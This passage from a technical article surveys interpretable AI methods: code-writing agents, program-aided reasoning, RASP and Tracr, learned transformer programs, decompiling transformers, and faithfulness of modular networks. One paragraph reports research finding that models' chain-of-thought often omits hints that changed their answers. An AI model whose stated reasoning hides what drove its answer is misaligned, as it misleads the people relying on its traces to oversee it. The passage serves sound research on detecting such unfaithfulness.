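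Coding agents also do well against video generators, which are monolithic networks too. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 500 tasks, each of which gives a picture and an instruction to carry out in a video. A video model generates the frames directly, while a coding agent writes a program that draws them. The best three agents, which used GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.923, 0.894 and 0.893 out of 1. The best video model scored 0.670, even though it had trained on the same kinds of task. The agents had up to 30 minutes for each task, while the video models made a single attempt. The pictures also have flat colours and exact shapes, which suit code, so the agents' advantage could well disappear on ordinary video.

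### Reasoning that runs and reasoning that is only written

The same division of labour works for text. In *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models, Gao, Madaan and colleagues had Codex write its solution to a word problem as Python and left the calculation to an interpreter. Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 59. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the model writes out its reasoning, perhaps "12 trays of 8 make 96, and 96 minus 59 is 37", and predicts every number itself. With PAL, it writes `left = 12 * 8 - 59`, and Python works out the 37. Codex solved 72.0% of a set of school maths problems with programs and 65.6% with written reasoning. When the researchers put much larger numbers into the problems, the scores fell to 61.2% and 23.1%. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in arithmetic, so the accuracy gap matters less now.

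Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues made the interpretability argument explicit in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In their system, a language model translates a question into a mixture of plain-language steps and code, and a solver runs the code to get the answer. The code therefore describes how the system got from the translation to the answer. Lyu and colleagues do not extend this claim to the translation, because how the language model produces it is still opaque.

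Chen and colleagues compared two systems that differed only in the reasoning step. In both, the same vision-language model read a row of handwritten 0s and 1s as text. Either a language model or a logic circuit then worked out from that text whether the number of 1s was odd. With three digits, the language model was right 51.06% of the time, which is about chance, and the circuit 97.37%. With seven digits, the language model scored 50.53% and the circuit fell to 60.31%, because the vision-language model's readings had become unreliable. The language model had only 7 billion parameters, and a current leading model would surely do better. But accuracy on the five-digit task rose by only two points between the smallest and largest versions tested, which differed by 29 billion parameters.

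VisualCoding provides a test with a stronger model. Liu and colleagues kept their finished programs the same and changed only how Gemini 3.1 Pro used them:

| Use of the program | TIR-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| No program, only visual tools | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| The model reads the program as a written procedure | 69.4% | 44.4% |
| The model can choose to run the program | 73.2% | 44.9% |
| The model receives the program's result and writes the answer | 75.5% | 45.5% |
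| The program's result is the answer | 76.3% | 47.1% |

On TIR-Bench, just over half of the loss came from asking the model to follow the procedure instead of letting it run the program. On MIRA, the biggest drop came when the model wrote the answer itself from the program's result. On TIR-Bench, the model given the program's result changed 10 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 4 wrong ones. These last differences are small, but they matter to a person reading the trace, because in the first four rows the answer need not follow from the program.

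The same is true of chain-of-thought reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, measured how often this reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Both models are now old, and hints are a special case because the questions were often easy enough to answer without long reasoning. In a different failure, reported by Liu and colleagues in 2026, an agent had written instructions to avoid the blue walls of a maze but described a route that went through one. A search program that treats walls as closed cannot choose a route through a wall it has recognised, although it can mistake a wall for a path.

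### What the code leaves out

Some programs contain only the result of reasoning done elsewhere. Luo and colleagues took 1,385 programs that had solved their own task and ran each on a different picture from the same family of tasks. In one family, the picture shows three circles of increasing size and the agent has to pick the fourth. Claude Code's program measured widths of 21, 39 and 57 pixels, found the constant difference of 18, predicted a width of 75 and looked for the candidate that matched. It would measure the new circles if given another picture. Codex, here OpenAI's coding agent, chose the same correct candidate, but its program contained only fixed coordinates and drawing commands, so it would highlight the same place on any picture.

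Of Claude Code's programs, 61% took their answer from the new picture, compared with 35% of Codex's, though Codex had the higher overall score. Programs that redrew the old answer were most common in tasks that required general knowledge (28%) or finding a rule (26%), and rare in tasks that required moving or changing objects (6%). The remaining programs fell between these two types. Some agents had found their fixed values with earlier scripts, which a person could look up in the session's log, but an agent that decided just by looking at the picture would leave no such script.

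Even when a program does all the reasoning itself, a person can't follow the steps inside the other models it calls. They can check what `find("muffin")` returned but not how GLIP recognised a muffin, and `llm_query` may return a false claim in a confident sentence. Surís and colleagues suggest replacing a function's output with an uninformative default, such as the whole picture for `find`, to see how much accuracy falls. This measures how much the system relies on the function but doesn't show how the function works.

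The code also doesn't show why the language model chose this program over another. Surís and colleagues asked ViperGPT for the car in the correct lane. When a comment in the prompt placed the photograph in the United States, the program looked for a car to the right of the centre, and when the comment placed it in the United Kingdom, it looked to the left. Both comparisons are easy to read and check, but neither program contains the rule behind them, that Americans drive on the right and the British on the left.

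## Transformers that can be read as programs

ViperGPT writes readable code that calls unreadable networks. Other researchers match the weights of the network itself to the lines of a program. They have converted hand-written programs into weights, restricted training so that the finished weights can be converted into a program, and extracted programs from networks trained in the ordinary way.

A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens*, which may be words, letters or numbers, and keeps a vector for each position in the sequence. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, each of the layer's *heads* computes a weighted average of information from positions in the sequence. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the existing vectors, and researchers call these running vectors the *residual stream*.

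### A language with the shape of a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language called RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. Every RASP program turns the input into an output of the same length, using operations that match the parts of a transformer:

- `select` compares every position with every other and returns a grid of yes/no values. This is the pattern of an attention head.
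- `aggregate` takes such a grid and a sequence of values, and gives each position the average of the values it selected. This is the averaging that the head does.
- Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every number, change each position on its own, as a feed-forward layer does.

In RASP, information can move between positions only through `select` and `aggregate`. RASP also has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

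This program counts how often each token occurs:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

For the input "hello", the first line produces the grid below, and `selector_width` returns the total of each row.

| | h | e | l | l | o | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| l | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
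| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Attention averages values instead of adding them up, so a transformer needs a trick to count. Suppose the input begins with a start marker, and every position selects the marker as well as its own matches. The marker holds a 1 and the letters hold a 0. An "l" selects three positions, so its average is 1/3, while an "h" selects two, so its average is 1/2. A feed-forward layer can then divide 1 by the average and subtract 1, which gives 2 for "l" and 1 for "h". The program fits into one layer with one head.

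A RASP program gives an upper limit on the size of transformer that a task requires. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best ones scored above 99.5% on all but one task. Making the transformers smaller usually reduced their accuracy. For example, reversing a sequence takes two layers in RASP, and average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% when the transformer had only one.

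The trained transformers did not necessarily use the program's method. Their attention clearly matched it on only one of the eight tasks, counting with a start marker. For sorting, the RASP program needs two layers, but transformers with one layer did about as well. They seem to have exploited the small alphabet by counting each symbol and writing out the sorted sequence from the counts. When Weiss and colleagues also trained the attention patterns to match the program, the transformers learned them and still scored above 99%. This is the same approach as labelling the steps of a module network, and it requires someone to have written the program already.

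### Compiling a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues' compiler worked out the size of the transformer but not its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built one that produces the weights too. It works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can return.
3. Translate each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block.
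4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Reserve a separate part of the residual stream for each result, and join the blocks together.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled transformer stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the token is an "x", and the last holds the fraction. Leon (2026) takes a similar approach in *Modular Neural Computer*, setting weights by hand for a network with an external memory.

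Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to produce networks whose workings are known in advance, so that researchers can check whether an interpretability tool identifies those workings correctly. Other researchers have since used it to test a method that automatically searches for the important parts of a network. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar, since compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones and nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

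They also tried to make the compiled transformers more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer numbers. Training adjusted only the compression and left the original weights fixed. It rewarded correct answers and penalised differences from the original at each layer. The fraction program still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. Their similarity was around 0.8, where 1 means identical direction. The original stored each token's target position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seems to have stored it as a single number. The source code therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training was designed to preserve that match.

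### Training a transformer that converts to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, made the correspondence with code a hard constraint. Nobody writes the program in their method. The transformer learns from examples, but it can only learn things that convert into Python:

- Each position holds a set of separate, named variables. At the start these are the token and its position. Every head or feed-forward block adds one new variable and cannot overwrite the others.
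- An attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. For each value of the query, it has exactly one key value to look for. It copies from the nearest match, or from the first position if nothing matches.
- A second type of head counts or adds up matches instead of copying.
- A feed-forward block is a lookup table with two input variables.

Because these choices are all-or-nothing, training begins with mixtures of the options, as in Stack-NMN. It then gradually lowers a setting called the temperature until each mixture is close to a single option. Finally, the method keeps the most likely option for each choice and prints the result as code.

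In one small task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in "a1b2b2a". The right answer is the number that followed that letter earlier in the input, here 1. The learned program has two heads. The first copies the previous token to each position, so the position of the "1" also records that an "a" came before it. The second finds a position with a recorded "a" and copies the token there, "1". Interpretability researchers had already found this pattern in ordinary transformers and named it an *induction head*.

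Friedman and colleagues then used seven tasks from Weiss and colleagues, with inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the two tasks about brackets. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated these and added two more. They also counted how often the whole output was right, since a sorted list with one wrong number is not sorted. These are the best models from each study:

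| Task | Tokens right, 2023 | Tokens right, 2026 | Whole answers right, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Count the tokens that share a frequency | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
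| Add two numbers | – | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Add, with hints about digit positions | – | 91.5% | 39.7% |

Ordinary transformers did better on most of the seven original tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and more symbols. Friedman and colleagues blame the training more than the constraints, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to produce.

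Even the accurate programs differ from what a person would write. One sorting program has about 300 lines, not counting the weights that turn its variables into an answer. One of its heads checks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling the later ones. If there is a 1, the program becomes more likely to put it in the first or second place. This rule of thumb suits short lists, and the program combines many like it. Variable names such as `attn_0_3_outputs` don't describe what the variables mean, so they can't mislead a reader the way `find[dogs]` can.

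### What the code reveals about mistakes

The code does make it possible to trace an error. One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs scored 100% on its test set, but a logic solver found that it failed on seven 4s in a row, answering 6 at every position. The code shows that the program correctly counts 7, but then chooses its answer from a list of labels that stops at 6, because no training example had 7 as an answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens from six symbols. The code showed what to fix, but this last check didn't depend on it, since any small network can be run on every input.

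The ranking programs are harder to understand. They have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components each. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. The program chooses each token of the answer by adding up scores, and Lee and colleagues separated the scores for the second place:

| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
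| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The program had counted the 4s correctly, but the learned weights used that count to penalise the right answer more than the wrong one. This explains one mistake on one input, but Lee and colleagues do not claim to have recovered the whole ranking method. Someone who can read every line of the program still wouldn't know that method.

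The conversion to definite choices can also destroy a good solution. Partway through training on addition, one model got 90.5% of whole answers right while it still used mixtures, but the code extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right. In another task, five models reached more than 99.8% with mixtures, and only one was still perfect at the end. The Python matches the final, discrete network exactly, but that network may be much worse than the one found earlier in training. Lee and colleagues raised whole-answer accuracy on addition to 76.3% by changing the training examples and using larger models.

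### Recovering code from an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took small transformers trained in the usual way and rewrote their weights as programs in a new dialect of RASP called D-RASP. The transformers were built like GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. D-RASP uses graded attention weights, as real transformers do, whereas in RASP each position is either attended to or not.

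The rewriting is ordinary algebra. At the start, the vector at position *i* is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position, E tᵢ + P pᵢ. Here tᵢ and pᵢ are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token or position it is, and *E* and *P* are matrices of learned weights. An attention head compares positions *i* and *j* using two more matrices, *Q* and *K*:

score(i, j) = (E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E tⱼ + P pⱼ)

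Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them is

tᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tⱼ

and the matrix in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token. It lists how strongly each token attends to each other token. The remaining terms give similar tables for token and position, position and token, and position and position. The original vectors may have hundreds of dimensions that mean nothing to a reader, but the rows and columns of these tables have names. Each table becomes a `select` line in the program.

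One part of the transformer gets in the way. Layer normalisation rescales a vector by its own spread, which is different for each input, so one can't multiply it out in advance. Huang and colleagues replace it with a constant scaling:

(x − x̄) / √(σ² + ε) · γ + β  →  (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

On the left, x̄ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ² is their variance, ε is a small constant, and γ and β are learned. On the right, γ′ is a new constant. If this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program provably gives the same output as the transformer for every input. In practice, Huang and colleagues accept the replacement if the predictions stay the same on at least 90% of inputs.

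The exact program is far too long to read. Each result can pass through any head of the next layer or skip the layer, so the number of variables multiplies from layer to layer. A model with four layers of four heads has 2,000 variables before the last layer. Every pair of variables needs its own `select` line in each of the last layer's four heads, which accounts for 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

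Huang and colleagues therefore remove everything that makes no difference to the predictions. They give each connection an adjustable gate that can replace the connection's contribution with a constant. Training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the program's predictions close to the model's. They do this in stages, starting with groups of lines, so the full program never has to be held in memory. They then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query".

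The result counts as a success if the program's output matches the model's token for token on at least 90% of inputs. Huang and colleagues say they chose this threshold by common sense. A program that passes could still differ from the model on one input in ten, and those inputs may include the unusual ones that a person most wants explained.

The model with 16 million lines had learned to find the most frequent token in a sequence. After pruning, three lines remained. The program averages all the tokens to get the share of each. It then uses the shares as scores and picks the token with the highest score. For "hello", the shares are 0.2 each for "h", "e" and "o" and 0.4 for "l", so the answer is "l". A model with only one layer gave an equivalent program.

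### Success and failure by task

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table gives results for one good model per task:

| Task | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 99.7% | yes |
| Majority of two symbols | 100.0% | yes |
| Three interleaved majority questions | 97.9% | yes |
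| Sort | 100.0% | yes |
| Count from one number to another | 99.3% | yes |
| Copy, with no repeated tokens | 99.1% | yes |
| Copy backwards, with no repeated tokens | 99.6% | yes |
| Copy, with no repeated pairs of tokens | 99.7% | yes |
| Copy, with repeats | 0.0% | no |
| Is the number of 1s even? | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 0.0% | no |

The copying program is an induction head again. Suppose the sequence is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23. The program looks in the original for the token preceded by 23, finds 6, and writes it. If 23 occurred twice, this rule would not determine which occurrence to continue from, and indeed none of the models learned to copy long sequences with repeats.

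Another 17 tasks used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The model had to list every symbol that could come next.

| Result | Languages |
|---|---|
| Accurate on long inputs, program recovered (9) | only 1s; "10" repeated; blocks of 0s, 1s, 0s and 1s in that order; blocks of a, b, c, d and e in that order; any a's and b's, then d, then any b's and c's; an even number of a's; brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep |
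| Accurate on long inputs, no program (5) | no three 0s in a row; "aaaa" repeated; "abab" repeated; any 0s, 1s and 2s, then 0, then only 2s; brackets nested up to 3 deep |
| Inaccurate on long inputs, no program (3) | no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s; even length with an even number of 1s; numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of 3 |

All five failures in the middle row came from layer normalisation, which those models needed. This is clearest in the languages with nested brackets, where it would be odd for depth 3 to have no simple solution when depths 2, 4 and 12 have one. A failed decompilation therefore doesn't prove that a model has no readable method.

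### Short programs and longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a restricted dialect of RASP in which each position can use only the positions before it, as in a language model. This work and later theory led to the conjecture that a transformer will succeed on inputs longer than any it was trained on (*length generalisation*) if the task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues' results support one explanation, that the transformer has learned such a program. The rule "find where the previous token was 23" works the same way at length 150 as at length 50. A model that has instead learned many shortcuts, each good for certain lengths or positions, has no short program to recover and fails on longer inputs.

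A model can become decompilable during training as it gets better at handling longer inputs. After 1,400 steps, one copying model was right on 99.9% of inputs up to length 50 but only 81.0% of inputs of length 101 to 150, and Huang and colleagues could not decompile it. By the end of training, it was right on 99.1% of the longer inputs, and their method recovered its program.

Part of the pattern, however, comes from how Huang and colleagues measured agreement. A program had to match the model on inputs of all lengths up to 150, so it had to reproduce the errors of any model that fails on long inputs. They checked this with six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it. When the program only had to match on the shorter inputs, three of the six became decompilable. So some models use a fairly simple method that works only on short inputs, while others use a complicated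 one even where they are right.

Generalising and decompiling also matched less closely when the researchers trained ten models for each of the eight successful tasks, changing only the random starting weights. For the most frequent token, majority and sorting, all ten models generalised and decompiled. For copying without repeated pairs, all ten generalised but only seven decompiled. For the interleaved majority questions, none of the ten reached 90% on long inputs, yet two decompiled.

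### How much a short program leaves to the reader

Line counts make these programs look simpler than they are. In the sorting task, the model writes the numbers in order, and at each step its program looks for the smallest number larger than the current one. The line that does this contains a table of attention scores for about 150 numbers against 150 others, more than 22,000 entries in all. Another line applies a learned function that matched nothing in the library. Huang and colleagues fed it sample inputs and concluded that it picks the strongest candidate, or ends the list if there isn't one. Their interpretation seems convincing, but a person had to supply it, as with Friedman and colleagues' variables.

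Several programs can also produce the same behaviour, so a program that gives the right answers isn't necessarily the one a given model implements. Huang and colleagues found two methods for copying without repeated pairs. One collects statistics on groups of three tokens, and the other uses only attention. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count and look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva turned each program into 100 different transformers, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy was little help in distinguishing the methods.

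Their test checks whether two models share a method, and it works without a description of that method. It changes parts of the first model that don't affect its answers, which produces variants that should still work in the same way. It then compares how closely the variants' internal vectors resemble one another with how closely they resemble those of the second model. If the two models share a method, there should be no consistent difference between these similarities, and the score is close to 1. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting programs scored 0.01.

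### Programs for language

Most of these tasks have an exact rule, which ordinary language lacks. Friedman and colleagues also trained one of their programs to mark the names of people, places and organisations in Reuters news, using sentences of at most 32 words and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for always choosing each word's most common label.

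To handle so many words, the program sorts them into 32 groups in four different ways. In one grouping, group 3 includes "at", "In" and "Saturday", and group 9 includes "Australia", "France" and "Spain". One head copies the previous word's group, and if that is group 3, the current word is more likely to be a place. A reader can follow this rule and see why it would help with "in Baltimore". Friedman and colleagues describe such a program as a collection of readable clues rather than a single algorithm. To understand why it labelled a particular word as it did, a reader has to see how all the clues added up.

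People can also write a program for a language task by hand. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) presents a RASP program for a benchmark that tests whether a system can translate English sentences with new word combinations into logical forms. The program first looks up each word's part of speech and, for each verb, up to four verb types, because a verb such as "liked" can appear in several constructions. Such a program can show that a transformer could in principle do the task, but it does not describe what a trained transformer does.

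Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because it learns from varied text that involves both grammar and facts about the world. Their method also assumes GPT-2's way of representing positions, which most newer models have replaced. They think it more likely that a language model contains small programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found induction heads in real language models.

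Sun and Toneva looked for shared methods in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, using models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Similarity scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that had traced the mechanisms by hand. If the result holds more widely, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one. They would still have to work out what the small model is doing, because the test only compares methods.

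## Checking that the steps shown are the steps taken

A readable program can mislead a person even when its answers are right. A step may do a different job from the one its name describes, or it may do the right job but the answer doesn't depend on it. Researchers check for the first problem by comparing each step's output with what a person would expect, and for the second by changing a step's output and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

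### Scoring each module against its name

Subramanian and colleagues call a network *module-wise faithful* if the output of every module is close to what a person would expect from its name. They test this as follows:

1. Give the network the correct program for each example, so that a parser's mistakes don't count against the modules.
2. Have people mark the correct output of every step.
3. Run the program and record what each module returns.
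4. Score the match for each type of module and for the whole program.

Their image examples come from NLVR2, a dataset in which each example has two photographs and a sentence that the system must label true or false. They used the question decompositions in the Break dataset to generate correct programs for 26,311 training examples and 5,772 development examples. Experts then drew the correct boxes for every step of 536 development examples. They also gave the network the correct programs during training.

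A module counts as choosing one of the object detector's boxes if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. A chosen box is correct if it matches one that the annotator drew, which means that the area the two boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together. The score combines two fractions:

precision = correct chosen boxes / all chosen boxes

recall = annotated boxes that a chosen box matches / all annotated boxes

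F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a picture has two dogs, and `find[dogs]` chooses two boxes around the same dog and one around a cat. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. Subramanian and colleagues average F1 over all examples. The detector doesn't always propose a suitable box, so even perfect modules could score at most 0.89.

With end-task supervision and a flexible counting module, the network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, close to the 71.7% achieved by LXMERT, the monolithic network it builds on. But its steps rarely returned the right boxes, giving a faithfulness F1 of 0.11, and a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed this.

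A low score may only mean that a module does its intended job badly. In the error analysis, `find` scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, which are small and rare in the data. The metric can't distinguish a module that misses its targets from one that has taken over another module's work. You can tell them apart by repainting a dog in the image and checking whether the output of `find[dogs]` changes.

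### How one module takes over another's work

The program for counting black dogs is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. If `find[dogs]` returns only the black dogs, `filter[black]` can pass on everything it receives and the count will still be right. Two features of the design make the network more likely to divide the work in unintended ways like this.

LXMERT processes the whole sentence before any module runs, and it mixes information from each word into the others. In "black dogs", `find` can therefore receive some information about "black" even if it uses only the vector for "dogs". In one example, `find[llamas]` found no llamas in a picture that contained some, presumably because the sentence also included "eating" and the module searched for llamas that were eating.

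The flexible `count` module causes a different problem. It receives image features as well as the box probabilities, so it can learn to recognise the black dogs itself. The error in the final answer then gives little information about what `find` and `filter` should have returned. In another of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three.

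A flexible `count` can also hide mistakes that would otherwise show up in the answers. The program for "All the dogs are black" compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. With simple counting, if `find[dogs]` returned only black dogs, the two numbers would be equal and the answer would always be "true".

### Three remedies and what they cost

Subramanian and colleagues first made counting simpler. Their Sum-count module adds up the boxes' probabilities, so if the total is too high, the probabilities it received must be wrong, and training corrects the modules that supplied them. But it counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. Graph-count reduces both problems by giving less weight to overlapping and unlikely boxes. It has fewer than 300 learned numbers and, like Sum-count, it doesn't receive the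 image features.

They also trained `find` and `filter` on labelled steps before the main training, using questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, whose photographs already had labelled objects. This requires no labels for NLVR2 itself, but it requires a related dataset that has them.

The last remedy is to blank out every word that a module isn't supposed to use before LXMERT processes the sentence for that module. `find[llamas]` then has no access to "eating", and in the example above it chose the right boxes.

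| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, surrounding words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretraining on labelled steps | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Pretraining did not reduce accuracy, but hiding the words without pretraining reduced it by 2.3 points. Together, all the remedies reduced accuracy by 2.5 points compared with flexible counting, and brought faithfulness to just over half of the ceiling. Faithfulness rose from 0.12 to 0.52 for `find`, but fell from 0.27 to 0.21 for `relocate`, which moves from one object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue.

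How large the improvement looks depends on the scoring. Subramanian and colleagues tried three alternatives:

| Way of scoring | Flexible counting | All remedies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over each use of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, no penalty for boxes that overlap slightly with a correct one | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

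The remedies help under every method, so the direction of the result is reliable. The figure of 0.11 is less reliable, and it doesn't mean that 11% of the steps are right.

### Labels and catch-all modules in text

For text, Subramanian and colleagues annotated 215 questions from DROP with the stretches of text, or *spans*, that each module should pick out. A module spreads an attention of 1 over the words of the paragraph, and its score is

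I = −Σᵢ log( Σⱼ pⱼ )

The inner sum adds up the attention *p* on the words of span *i*, and the outer sum runs over all the correct spans. A lower score is better. Suppose `find[field goals]` should pick out two field goals. If it puts half of its attention on each, the score is 1.39. If it puts 0.98 on the longest field goal and 0.01 on the other, the score is 4.63. Since the attention adds up to 1, the best possible score for two spans is 1.39, and the best possible score rises with the number of spans. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions but mean little on their own.

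| Training | Answers (F1, out of 100) | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs for 4,000 questions | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| The same, with labels for some module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| No correct programs, with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No correct programs, without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 |

Simple rules generated the labels automatically, and only for the modules that find numbers and dates. Modules without labels also improved. The score for `find`, where lower is better, fell from 13.7 to 7.6, probably because the modules that use its output now had a clearly defined function.

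Removing the catch-all `extract-answer` module made the other modules more faithful but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points. Removing the sorting and comparison modules seems to have hurt both faithfulness and the answer score. Without them, the program for the longest touchdown is only `find[touchdown]`, so `find` has to do the sorting too. Subramanian and colleagues describe 8.4 as a deterioration, which it is only relative to 6.5, so this version presumably had the labels as well.

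The network trained on correct programs gave better answers than either network trained without them, but its modules had the worst faithfulness score in the table.

### Making related questions agree

Labels for module outputs are expensive when no simple rule can produce them. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, used pairs of questions that share a step. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both begin with `find[field goals]`, so on the same paragraph this step should return the same thing. If it returns attention *p* for one question and *q* for the other, training adds a penalty of

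KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero when the two are identical. Nobody has to know the right output, or even the answer to the second question, so the researchers could also make up partners such as "What were the field goals?"

On their selection of DROP questions, the answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5, slightly above the 72.8 of the black-box model MTMSN. The faithfulness score improved from 46.3 to 13.0. (These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, which come from other training data and a different set of models.)

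Two steps can also agree on the wrong output. In a smaller experiment with questions about the longest, the shortest and the number of events, the network without pairs tended to go straight to the longest field goal when the question asked for it, so `find` did the sorting. Pairing only the "longest" and counting questions hardly helped:

| Paired questions | Score on counting questions | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
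|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and counting | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| Longest and shortest | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| All three | 58.8 | 25.9 |

With "longest" and counting questions, `find` can satisfy the penalty by returning only the longest field goal for the made-up partner too. When "shortest" questions share the same partner, no single field goal works for all of them, and the easiest way for `find` to give matching outputs is to return every field goal. A second task can rule out a reasoning shortcut in neuro-symbolic systems in a similar way.

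### Faithful modules and new combinations

Subramanian and colleagues found that, on images, networks whose modules did their own jobs more faithfully were no better at unfamiliar programs, though one would expect them to be. If anything, the least faithful network did best. The researchers trained the networks on short programs and tested them on longer ones. They also tested them on programs with more filters than any in training, and on programs that combined two modules never seen together.

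The text results were very different. The training questions required finding a maximum or checking whether one number was greater than another, and the test questions required finding a minimum or checking whether one number was less than another. With correct programs supplied, the score was 32.3 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them. A likely reason for the gain is that these operations are mostly fixed arithmetic, which works in an unfamiliar program as long as the input numbers are right. Gupta and colleagues' pairs also helped, raising the score on arithmetic questions with unseen program structures from 29.5 to 47.2.

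The image experiments show that a moderate improvement in faithfulness doesn't guarantee any improvement on new combinations. They are limited evidence against the idea that faithfulness helps, because even the most faithful image network reached only about half of the maximum faithfulness score, and its modules were still doing a good deal of each other's work.

### Clear steps and predictable answers

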